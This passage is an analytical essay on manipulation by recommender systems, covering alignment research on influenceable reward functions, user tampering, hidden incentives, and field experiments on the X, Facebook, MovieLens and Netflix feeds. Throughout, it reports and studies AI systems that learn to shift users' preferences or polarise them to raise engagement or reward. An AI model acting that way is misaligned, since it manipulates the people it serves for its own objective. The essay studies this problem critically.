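Sunstein once defined manipulation as influence that fails to sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, he is more sceptical that a definition can capture the ordinary concept exactly. He proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, and thinks a rough definition is enough to identify the forms that governments should regulate. He applies the idea to artificial intelligence, nudges and "sludge", which means making something needlessly difficult to discourage people from doing it. An example would be a pension plan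 that anyone could join with one click but leave only by posting three forms. Sunstein's approach suits practices that lawmakers can describe in advance, but it is harder to apply to software that finds its own ways of influencing people.

### Systems without intentions

Suppose a company's software tries out thousands of layouts, notifications and videos, and keeps whatever makes people stay longer. It could easily arrive at methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, though perhaps nobody chose them or even knows what they are. Noggle's early theory requires someone who is trying to lead the target astray, and the software's makers may not have intended that. Influence can be hidden without anyone intending it, but being hidden isn't enough to make it manipulation, since dull weather can lower people's spirits without their noticing and doesn't manipulate them.

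Some philosophers conclude that machines manipulate only in a loose sense. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt compare manipulation by systems that maximise engagement to collective action, which may not match any one person's intentions. This comparison may be the right way to think about responsibility, but we still need a way to tell which influences are manipulative.

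Klenk himself defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether the method shows that person any reasons there may be for doing so. The manipulator need not want to deceive or harm anyone. Janice's father, Mark and Iago all fit this definition, and so does a politician who gives excellent arguments only because they win votes.

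We can apply the definition to how a feed ranks videos. Suppose the software scores each video only by how many minutes the man will probably watch. A clear comparison of two taps scores 12, and an angry video about dishonest plumbers scores 13, so he sees the angry one first. If we removed everything he could learn from the angry video and he would probably still watch for 13 minutes, its rank would stay the same. Helping him to see reasons affects a video's rank only if it changes how long he is likely to watch.

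The definition still requires someone with an aim, and it is debatable whether software has one. It seems safer to apply the definition to the company, which wants people to keep watching and chose its method without caring whether it shows them any reason to. That indifference is the company's fault, so it can't excuse itself by saying that it never intended the angry videos.

Klenk's definition is broad enough to include parents who distract a toddler from a tantrum, and probably comedians, who want laughs and don't care how they get them. Klenk accepts that manipulation is often harmless and treats its morality as a separate question. So even after finding that the company is careless, we still have to ask how much harm its carelessness does and whether an honest method was available. Even well-meant manipulation can be regrettable. Someone who manipulates a friend into staying away from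 a violent partner may be right to do it, but it would have been better to persuade her.

### Is steering innocent because it is inevitable?

Defenders of nudges often point out that nobody can present a choice neutrally. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to say one of them first. If steering is inevitable, they argue, doing it on purpose can't be manipulative.

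The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones uses the crush to bump him out of the door just as it closes. Jones isn't excused for that bump just because some bumping was inevitable.

The example defeats the argument as it stands, but it doesn't show that all deliberate steering is wrong. If Jones had used the crush to ease a child away from the door, nobody would have minded. The manager has to put something at eye level, and likewise needs a good reason for choosing what goes there. "It helps customers eat the way most of them say they want to" is a much better reason than "the cake has the highest profit margin".

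Steering is also less inevitable than the argument suggests. An employer doesn't need a pension default, because it can ask every new worker to tick yes or no. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues (2009) found that at a company that did this, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when workers had to ask to join. Similarly, a feed has to show some video first, but its makers don't have to rank videos by viewing time or start the next one automatically.

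### The pension plan and the video feed

If the employer's welcome letter explains that workers are in the plan unless they return the form, the pension default is not hidden or a trick, and it puts hardly any pressure on workers. Klenk's definition is less favourable to the default, because an employer who picks it knowing that people largely don't get round to changing defaults is relying on something other than the workers' reasons to save. This seems a mild form of manipulation at worst, since the employer can say openly which option it favours and why.

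The default can still harm some workers. Suppose one has a credit card debt at 20% interest and the pension fund earns 5%. Leaving aside tax and any employer contribution, every hundred pounds she puts into the plan earns her five pounds a year and costs her twenty in card interest. By her own judgment she should opt out, but the inertia that helps her colleagues save makes her less likely to do so. The employer could help by mentioning such cases in the letter, or by making everyone choose. Because the default probably hasn't changed her preferences, we can at least ask her whether it has made her better off.

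The feed is harder to assess because it may involve neither trickery nor pressure. Whether its influence counts as hidden depends on how much the man would have to know about it. He probably knows that the company wants him to keep watching, but not why it showed him this video tonight. Under Klenk's definition, a company that ranks videos only by viewing time is manipulating him, even if he enjoys every one.

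Thaler and Sunstein's standard doesn't help much, because the man's judgment has changed along with how he spends his evenings. The employer could name the choice it was steering workers towards before any of them started work, but the makers of the feed could not have said in advance what it would lead him to like. If the feed had ranked videos differently, he might have come to like something else, or he might have gone to bed after repairing the tap.

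## Judging influence by baselines and incentives

AI researchers face the same problem as Thaler and Sunstein when they decide what to train a system to maximise. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. Engineers usually assume that each user has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the user prefers them. But if the system can change what a user prefers, the user has different reward functions at different times, and the engineers have to decide which one the system should maximise.

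Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the user is always in some "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they rate outcomes, and each state has its own reward function. The system's actions can move the user from one state to another. Cognitive states include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so not every change of state is a preference shift.

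### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In their main example, a recommender can either show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. Showing him the videos turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one if he already is. Doing nothing leaves him in his original state or returns him to it. Bob's ratings depend on his state:

| | Recommender does nothing | Recommender shows the videos |
|---|---|---|
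| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob would not want the videos even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and converted Bob would want them even if he stopped being one. So no policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) is best by both Bobs' ratings.

Suppose the engineers train the recommender to maximise Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. The first video gives a reward of −100, because original Bob rates it, but every later video gives 100. Over H steps, showing videos throughout gives a total of 100(H − 1) − 100, while doing nothing gives 10H.

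| Steps | Do nothing | Show videos throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The recommender does best by leaving Bob alone if the horizon (the number of steps that count) is one or two, and by converting him if it is three or more. Real recommenders resemble this set-up when engineers train them to maximise total clicks over a long period, since each click reflects what the user wanted at that moment. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for simple cases with two states and no return to the first. If the user's average satisfaction can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the recommender does better by making the change once the horizon is long enough.

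If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps his rating of −100 for the first video is far too mild. Over ten steps, he would have to rate it below −800 to make doing nothing the better policy. But if the original Bob may exaggerate his ratings to prevent the change, the converted Bob may exaggerate his to bring it about, and neither has any reason to stop. Adding the ratings together also assumes that 100 means the same to both of them, which is debatable.

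The engineers could shorten the horizon instead. A recommender that looks only two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, and it can't learn methods of influence that take longer than that. But it also ignores harms that come later. Misleading headlines win clicks today and lose readers' trust over the following months, so a recommender that counts only the next click will use them. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a recommender that looks far enough ahead to avoid misleading people may also learn how to get them addicted.

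### Serving the preferences people start with

Since the trouble seems to come from counting the ratings Bob gives after his conversion, the engineers might rate every step by the preferences he had at the start. If the recommender starts before Bob has seen any conspiracy videos, each video scores −100 and it doesn't show them. If it starts afterwards, each video scores 100 and it keeps showing them. If Bob then loses interest after a long talk with his sister, his initial preferences still imply that the recommender should get him interested again, whatever he wants now. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because he will probably give the same answer as long as he is still watching the videos.

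Serving initial preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though he would hate being one. He isn't trying to become one, but his assistant could motivate him. An assistant that serves his initial preferences urges him to write, and keeps urging him after he comes to rate his life at −10 a day. This is less clearly wrong than converting Bob, since Derek cared more about poetry than about happiness. But few people would want an assistant that held them to an old ambition forever.

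### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that engineers might give a system. Most of them protect original Bob but fail elsewhere.

| Objective | How it scores the system's actions | Original Bob | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the user's preferences at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | By the preferences the user ends up with | Converts him | Ignores every objection the user had before the change |
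| Initial | By the preferences the user started with | Leaves him alone | Locks preferences in, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the user would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't help people improve on that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the system may not alter the course of the user's preferences | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |
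| Myopic | By current preferences, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Uses misleading headlines, and keeps converted Bob converted |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Someone has to pick, and serving the chosen preferences can still change them |
| ParetoUD | Must be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the user could have | Leaves him alone | Usually recommends doing nothing |

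Judging by final preferences is even worse for Bob than judging moment by moment. Over a single step, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10, so the recommender has an incentive to convert him even without a long horizon. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training assistants roughly resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

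ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if, in every state they could reach, the user would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. If several policies pass, the system must pick one whose rating in one state can't be improved without lowering its rating in another. Original Bob rejects the videos, so the recommender does nothing. But the same rule would stop an app from helping a smoker to quit if, in even one state they could reach, the smoker would rather be left alone.

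The rule can also be too permissive. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, aims for two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Under ParetoUD, the assistant should do this, because every version of Charlie would rate drinking two units above drinking one. But Charlie rated his day at −1 before he became anxious, and now he rates it at −5. The rule doesn't account for this drop because each version of Charlie can rate only what happens to him, not becoming a different version of himself. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such meta-preferences and suggest adding them.

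### Distance from a baseline

Several of these objectives compare the user with a baseline, the course their preferences would have taken without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had already turned this comparison into a measurement. They doubted that anyone could list all the bad ways for preferences to change, so they listed a few "safe shifts" that they trusted and measured how far a recommender took people from those. The distance is

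D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · bₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ stands for their preferences at that time, and bₜ stands for the preferences they would have had on the safe course. The product xₜ · uₜ is the value of the item to someone with preferences uₜ, and E is an average over everything left to chance. So D adds up how much more people value what they pick than they would have without the recommender's influence.

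Suppose the man with the video feed values a video on his new subject at 9, and would have valued it at 2 on the safe course. Each such video adds 7 to the distance, so ten of them add 70. A tap-repair video adds nothing if he values it as much as he would have on the safe course. Oddly, a feed that made him enjoy his videos less than before would push the distance below zero, which could cancel out a harmful change elsewhere.

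Ideally, the safe course for people's preferences would be the one they would follow if people could see and take in everything available. Nobody can observe that, so Carroll and colleagues used the preferences people would develop if a recommender picked items at random. In 2022 they tested the idea on simulated users, who gradually came to prefer whatever they expected to be shown. Some recommenders looked only one step ahead, while others planned over a longer period. The penalised recommenders also had to choose items that users would have valued both with their initial preferences and with the preferences they would have developed under the random recommender. The last column of the table is the difference between the two columns before it.

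| Recommender | Value of items by current preferences | Value by random-baseline preferences | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users toward tastes that made them more predictable. Judged by the preferences they would have had if shown random items, their eventual choices had negative value. The penalty removed most of this shift from the baseline and reduced engagement by about 30%. A recommender can be expected to do well on a measure it was trained on, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which manipulation would increase engagement. The result shows that engineers can train a system to keep users' preferences near a baseline,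 but not how far real recommenders move them from one.

A company would also have to estimate the distance without seeing anyone's preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this from records of what users had seen and picked. For one unpenalised recommender, the model estimated a distance of 5.0 when the true distance was 8.2, though it still ranked the recommenders correctly.

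Kanwal and Tran would turn the distance into a limit. At each time t, they compare a person's expected preferences with the system and with a baseline policy, and call the gap Δₜ. They then require

Σ Δₜ ≤ B and Δₜ ≤ δ at every t

B is a budget for total influence over the whole period, and δ is meant to limit how fast preferences shift. As written, though, δ limits how large the gap may be at any time, because Δₜ includes everything that has built up since the start. Suppose δ is 3. A system that moved Ruth's tastes by 3 points in a day and then stopped would stay within the limit, while one that moved them by 1 point a month would break it in the fourth month. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each gap with the one before. The formula also compares averages, so it could miss a system that was equally likely to push someone to either political extreme.

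### Good teachers and distant baselines

A good teacher changes people a great deal from how they would otherwise have been. Without the choir, Ruth would still find polyphony dull, so by this measure her choirmaster has influenced her at least as much as many feeds influence their viewers. A limit on influence strict enough to block those feeds might also block the choirmaster's teaching.

Kanwal and Tran partly anticipate this by letting the baseline vary with the setting. For an educational system, they suggest comparing its pupils with those of a human tutor. By that standard, a singing app that taught Ruth to love polyphony as a choirmaster would have done would show no gap. But choosing this baseline already requires the judgment we wanted from the test, because we picked a good tutor on the grounds that we approved of what good tutors do to people's preferences. The makers of the feed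 could compare it with a rival feed instead, and if both produced two-hour habits, the gap would again be zero. A tutoring system would also look worse the more it outdid human tutors at getting children to love mathematics.

Comparing people's lives with how they would have gone without any intervention doesn't avoid the problem, because those lives may have been bad. Kanwal and Tran concede that such a baseline is not enough when someone's preferences are already heading towards addiction or violence. The random recommender is also an odd stand-in for life without recommenders, since people without one ask their friends or search on their own. In the 2022 simulation, users' tastes drifted under the random recommender too, in the opposite direction from their drift under the trained ones.

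A large distance is therefore a reason to look more closely at how someone changed, as Carroll and colleagues intended, but it doesn't by itself show that the influence was wrong.

### Whether changing the user pays

The choirmaster and the feed may change people by the same amount, but for different reasons. This suggests checking whether a system would act the same way if it got no reward for changing the user. If not, it is responding to an influence incentive, which is a reward for changing people instead of serving them as they are.

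Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) made this test precise in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They compare the policy a recommender has learned with the one it would have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on what users later want. If the two policies would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the recommender is exploiting what Kasirzadeh and Evans call "user tampering".

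They demonstrated it on five simulated users who received 30 political articles each, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Based on studies of polarisation on social media, the simulation made users more partisan when they saw articles from the other side. The recommender learned to identify a user's side, show them mostly articles from the opposite side, and then return to articles from their own. It used this strategy on everyone except the centrist. One left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so each right-wing article lost the recommender about 0.3 of a click. But if these articles raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones to the simulation's maximum of 75%, every later left-wing article would gain it 0.35 of a click. The recommender fails the test because, if the articles had no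 effect on users' views, it would gain nothing by showing right-wing articles to someone it already knew was left-wing.

A system can respond to such an incentive even when its designers reward it only for the present. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a simulated news site where a program learned to predict which articles readers would click on. Showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic. The researchers then trained 20 copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The predictions became more accurate, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. No copy was trained to plan ahead, but those that happened to make their readers more predictable scored well and were copied. Krueger and colleagues say that the incentive had been present all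 along and that the new training method revealed it. They tried moving the copies between groups of readers so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in two simpler tests but not on the simulated news site.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed removing the incentive from the training itself. Its method scores each action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action. If the default is to do nothing, the original Bob rates all ten conspiracy videos. They score −1,000 in total, compared with 100 for doing nothing, so the system has no incentive to convert him. Carroll and colleagues count this as a version of the natural-shifts objective. The method still relies on a baseline because it needs a default action.

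### Influence without an incentive

A system that gains nothing by changing people may change them anyway. Suppose a feed ranks videos only by how little they cost to send. Short videos are cheaper, so viewers see more of them and gradually lose patience for long ones. The company would have sent the same videos if nobody's tastes had changed, so the feed passes the test. The man's feed might also pass if its makers trained it to predict only how long he would watch the next video, yet he could still end up with his two-hour habit.

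Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves such side effects in place. The method is safe only if people's preferences are "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble at random or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, because most people can think critically even as others try to influence them from many directions. But they say that nobody knows how to prove that a system is stable, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings are stable.

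Removing a system's incentive to change people can even make it more careless about harming them. If misleading headlines gradually destroy readers' trust, a recommender that optimizes for long-term clicks will lose clicks by using them, so it has an incentive to stop. But if its engineers score every headline as though readers still trusted the site, that incentive disappears, because the scoring ignores the clicks lost to distrust as well as any gained by changing readers.

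Rewarding the system for keeping people as they are would be no better. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change someone's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. An assistant with an incentive to preserve them might hide a good argument from the nurse in case it changed her mind. Even a system with no incentive either way can hold people back if it relies on an old record of what they like. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on their own, while a recommender that uses their old preferences keeps showing them very little political content.

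The test can also fail a good influence. If Ruth's choirmaster earns a fee for each singer who comes back next term, he gains from making her love polyphony, and he might teach differently without the fee. The fee gives us a reason to check how he teaches, but he may have used only good music and patient explanation, and she may be glad of the result. An influence incentive makes harmful influence more likely, especially when the system can try thousands of methods and its makers don't look at which ones it uses. A company can act on the incentive before anyone has been harmed, but it can't test whether a person endorses a change until the person has changed.

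### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. Her AI trainer can urge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or leave her alone, in which case she is tired. When tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and being urged at −100. When energetic, she rates being left alone at −100 and being urged at 100, and she would want the trainer to urge her even when she was tired.

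Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same numbers as Bob, and the actions change her state in the same way, so the two cases have the same mathematical structure. Any rule that uses only this structure must either allow both changes or forbid both. Optimizing the real-time objective converts Bob and gets Diana off the sofa, while ParetoUD leaves them both alone. The two changes are equally far from a do-nothing baseline, and the rewards for making them are equal. But many people think the recommender should leave Bob alone and the trainer should encourage Diana. If they are right about both, no rule that uses only the mathematical structure can be correct.

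Some people will disagree about Diana. She may have good reasons to rest, and a trainer that ignores her refusals is at least paternalistic. But the argument doesn't depend on her. It works with any pair of changes that have the same structure, one acceptable and one unacceptable, and such pairs are easy to find among stories of education and corruption. A person who has learned to love novels and a person recruited by a cult may both have resisted at first, and both may now be glad they changed.

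We could try to separate such cases by recording more about them. It seems to matter that the conspiracy videos are false, and it would matter whether Diana had asked the trainer to push her when she was tired. Carroll and colleagues reply that recording everything relevant would be very hard, and that two different cases could still end up with the same or similar numbers. Even with a complete record, someone would have to decide that truth and consent matter more than, say, the time of day. We couldn't use the ratings to decide this, because original Bob and converted Bob would probably disagree about which videos are true.

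## What recommender systems do to preferences over time

Carroll and colleagues could stipulate that the videos converted Bob. With real people, researchers have to find out whether a recommender has changed what someone wants, and they can usually observe only what people watch, buy or say in surveys. The man with the video feed may have come to prefer his new subject, but the two hours a night he spends on it have at least five other possible explanations.

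| Explanation | In the man's case | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The feed keeps putting these videos in front of him | Show him other videos and see whether he goes looking for these |
| Information | He has found out that some videos on the subject are very good | Ask what he expects from a video before he watches it |
| Habit | He opens the app at ten every night without thinking | Interrupt the routine for a few weeks |
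| His own later choices | He has subscribed to channels that keep sending him videos | Reset his subscriptions |
| Drift | He would have become interested anyway | Compare him with similar people who had no feed |

People's answers to the same question can change even when no recommender is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each person answered 60 such questions in each of three to five sessions, spread over up to two weeks, and six of the questions came up repeatedly. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour. Some of this inconsistency was probably inattention, but the rules that best described a person's answers also differed slightly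 more between sessions that were further apart, so some people may really have been changing their minds.

Suppose 1,000 people split evenly between A and B, and a week later a random tenth of them change their answer. About 50 people move from A to B and about 50 from B to A. A researcher who looked only at individuals would find about 100 converts, though overall opinion has stayed about the same. Randomly assigning people to use the recommender or go without it deals with this problem, because noise and drift should affect both groups about equally. But researchers then learn only how much the recommender changed people on average, not which people it changed.

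### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In the default feed, an algorithm reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people.

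Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, so the random assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others, and left the rest as they were.

| | Off throughout | Switched on | On throughout | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
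| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Among people who started with X's chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on used X more and ended up with more conservative opinions than those who kept it off. For example, they gave more priority to inflation, immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

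Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. A lack of data doesn't explain this, since 3,759 people started with the algorithm on and only 1,206 with it off. Neither switching it on nor switching it off had a detectable effect on party identification, life satisfaction, or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

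About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. A smaller group let the researchers check with a browser extension, and 89% of them were on their assigned feed. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 1,078 didn't complete the last one. Dropout rates were nearly the same for the two feeds, though slightly higher among people who had to change feeds. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted the results, and concluded that it didn't explain them. Democrats' opinions seem to have hardly changed, so Republicans and independents probably account for most of the effect, but the sample was too small to be sure.

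The algorithm clearly affected opinions, but it is less clear that it affected preferences. Someone who comes to find the investigations into Trump unacceptable may have read new claims about them, true or false. A ranking of policy issues is closer to a preference, but people can move crime up their list because they now believe it is rising. Participants also answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, so the experiment didn't test whether the new opinions would last once people left those feeds.

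### The accounts people keep

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off did so little because people kept following the accounts it had introduced them to. They used the browser extension to compare the first 100 posts each person would see on each feed. Posts from news organisations made up 11% of the algorithmic feed and 27% of the chronological one. Political activists' posts made up 27% and 22%, and conservative posts 17% and 15%. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, which changed their chronological feeds too. If they had gone back to those feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been about 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

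This is good evidence that the algorithm changed whom people followed. The evidence that its effect on opinions persists is less direct, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence partly from a different group, people who were already using the algorithm and whose opinions stayed the same after they stopped. Those people may have differed from the ones who started on the chronological feed. X users had to seek out that feed, and the ones who did were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences changed the results little, but the researchers couldn't rule out differences they hadn't measured, such as a stronger desire for control.

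The algorithm seems to have both widened people's choices and steered them. Anyone on X could already have followed these activists, but the algorithm made unfamiliar accounts a practical option by showing them to people. Participants decided whether to follow an account, and they could unfollow it whenever they liked. But the algorithm determined which unfamiliar accounts they saw, and it showed them more activists and far fewer news organisations, whether or not they wanted that. An algorithm that introduced people to unfamiliar newspapers could have widened their choices just as much, and might well have led them to different opinions.

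X may not have intended this result. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted whatever held people's attention, which in this case was conservative content. The same kind of ranking might push people the other way in another country.

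To test how much the followed accounts matter, researchers could switch the algorithm off for everyone who had recently started using it, and restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half of them. If only that half returned to their earlier opinions, the newly followed accounts were maintaining the change. If neither half did, the opinions no longer depended on the algorithm or those accounts.

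### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Earlier experiments seemed more reassuring. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization. In related experiments on Facebook, researchers removed reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, and again detected no effect on opinions.

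The algorithms may still have influenced what people thought, because the people in these experiments had typically been using an algorithmic feed for years. Suppose a woman's opinions were at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 before she first used the algorithm, and it moved her to 55. If she would now stay at 55 without it, switching it off makes no difference. Switching it off would also make no difference if the algorithm had never moved her from 50. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off can't distinguish these two cases. To do that, researchers need people who aren't yet using it, like about a quarter of the participants in the X experiment.

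None of this shows that Meta's algorithms changed people's opinions. X in 2023 was a different platform with a different owner, and switching on Facebook's algorithm in 2020 might have done nothing either. Some experiments in which people left Facebook altogether found political effects. Leaving it in 2018 reduced polarization. Leaving before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, but that effect didn't meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance. But as Gauthier and colleagues point out, people who leave a platform lose the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm.

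Other experiments have reranked feeds specifically to study polarization. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, people's feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. A much longer trial, described in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings on three platforms for six months. Polarization fell, and people used the platforms as much as before. So a feed's ranking can affect how people feel about the other party, even though switching X's own algorithm on or off had no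 detectable effect on those feelings.

### Films people expect to like

Most recommenders suggest entertainment or products, where researchers can study tastes more directly. In 2013 Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues published three laboratory experiments on television programmes and jokes. The researchers showed participants a recommender's supposed prediction of how much they would like an item, after raising or lowering the number. Participants who saw higher predictions gave higher ratings, even though they had just watched or read the item themselves. This is anchoring, the tendency for people's judgments to stay close to a number they have recently seen. The effect's size depended on how reliable participants thought the recommender was.

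It isn't clear whether people enjoyed a programme more because they expected to, or enjoyed it the same amount and reported a higher number. People gave their ratings straight away, so the experiments also couldn't show whether they would still like the programme more a month later.

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, studied what recommendations do before people watch. In 2021, they ran an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each of about 1,000 users, they took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three groups of 250. The site could recommend films only from the first group. A survey showed users posters of films from the second group and some from the first, and asked how much they expected to like each film. This brought films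 in the second group to users' attention without recommending them. Films in the third group were neither recommended nor included in the survey.

Over six months, users watched about 1.2% of the films in the third group, 1.4% of those in the second and 3.0% of those in the first. So bringing films to users' attention added only 0.2 percentage points, while recommending them added 1.8. Some of that gap may come from repeated exposure, because a recommended film could stay on someone's home page from one visit to the next. But the survey answers suggest that information also mattered. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. They were also more likely to open the page with the film's trailer and synopsis. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a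 later version of the study, concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced users.

These users may have wanted the same things from a film as before, and learned which films offered them. Ruth was in the same position when her friend told her that the choir took beginners. The anchoring experiments make this a little less certain. MovieLens shows people a predicted rating, and if seeing it pulls their ratings towards it, the site's predictions will seem more accurate than they are.

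Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to measure how much of people's viewing on Netflix comes from recommendations. Most of them worked for Netflix. They fitted a model to the viewing of two million American users and checked it against an experiment that randomly changed how often the service recommended different kinds of title. They asked why people who get a recommendation for a title are more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. About 51% of the difference arose because they were already more likely to watch it, and 42% because the recommendation affected them more than it would have affected other people. Only 7% came from the effect the recommendation would have on anyone.

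Netflix therefore seems to be good at finding people who will like a title. But the 51% describes their tastes just before the recommendation, and earlier recommendations may have helped form those tastes. The model estimates what people like now from everything they have watched, including titles Netflix suggested. If someone watches ten crime dramas and then an eleventh, they may have liked crime dramas all along, or the first ten may have given them the taste. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these two possibilities.

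### A reminder to go to sleep

A recommender also learns about its users, which can make a temporary influence last. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record videos urging viewers to go to bed. For about a week, the software ranked these videos slightly higher for a randomly chosen tenth of users whenever they opened the app between one and five in the morning. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Only 18% of the first group received one of the videos, compared with 2% of the second, and the software stopped boosting the videos for each person once one had appeared.

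The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. That week, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night than the second, and 2.18% more time overall. The difference in overall use lasted about six weeks after the campaign. The difference in night use shrank more slowly and was still 3.6% in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender evidence of tastes it had missed. Some users liked celebrity videos, but the software had shown them too few to provide much evidence of this. When these users watched a reminder, the software recorded some evidence of their taste and adjusted their later recommendations. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommended videos about games was about 4% higher in the first group than in the second, and the share about books was about 2% lower. The categories that gained most tended to be those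 that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, stayed the same.

This explanation is plausible, though the effect is surprisingly large. The estimates imply that night use nearly doubled among people who saw a reminder only because of the boost, after a single video of less than thirty seconds. Luo and colleagues argue that habit wasn't the cause, because it would have repeated people's old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of videos. They may be right about the mix, but a week of late nights could still have started a habit of staying up.

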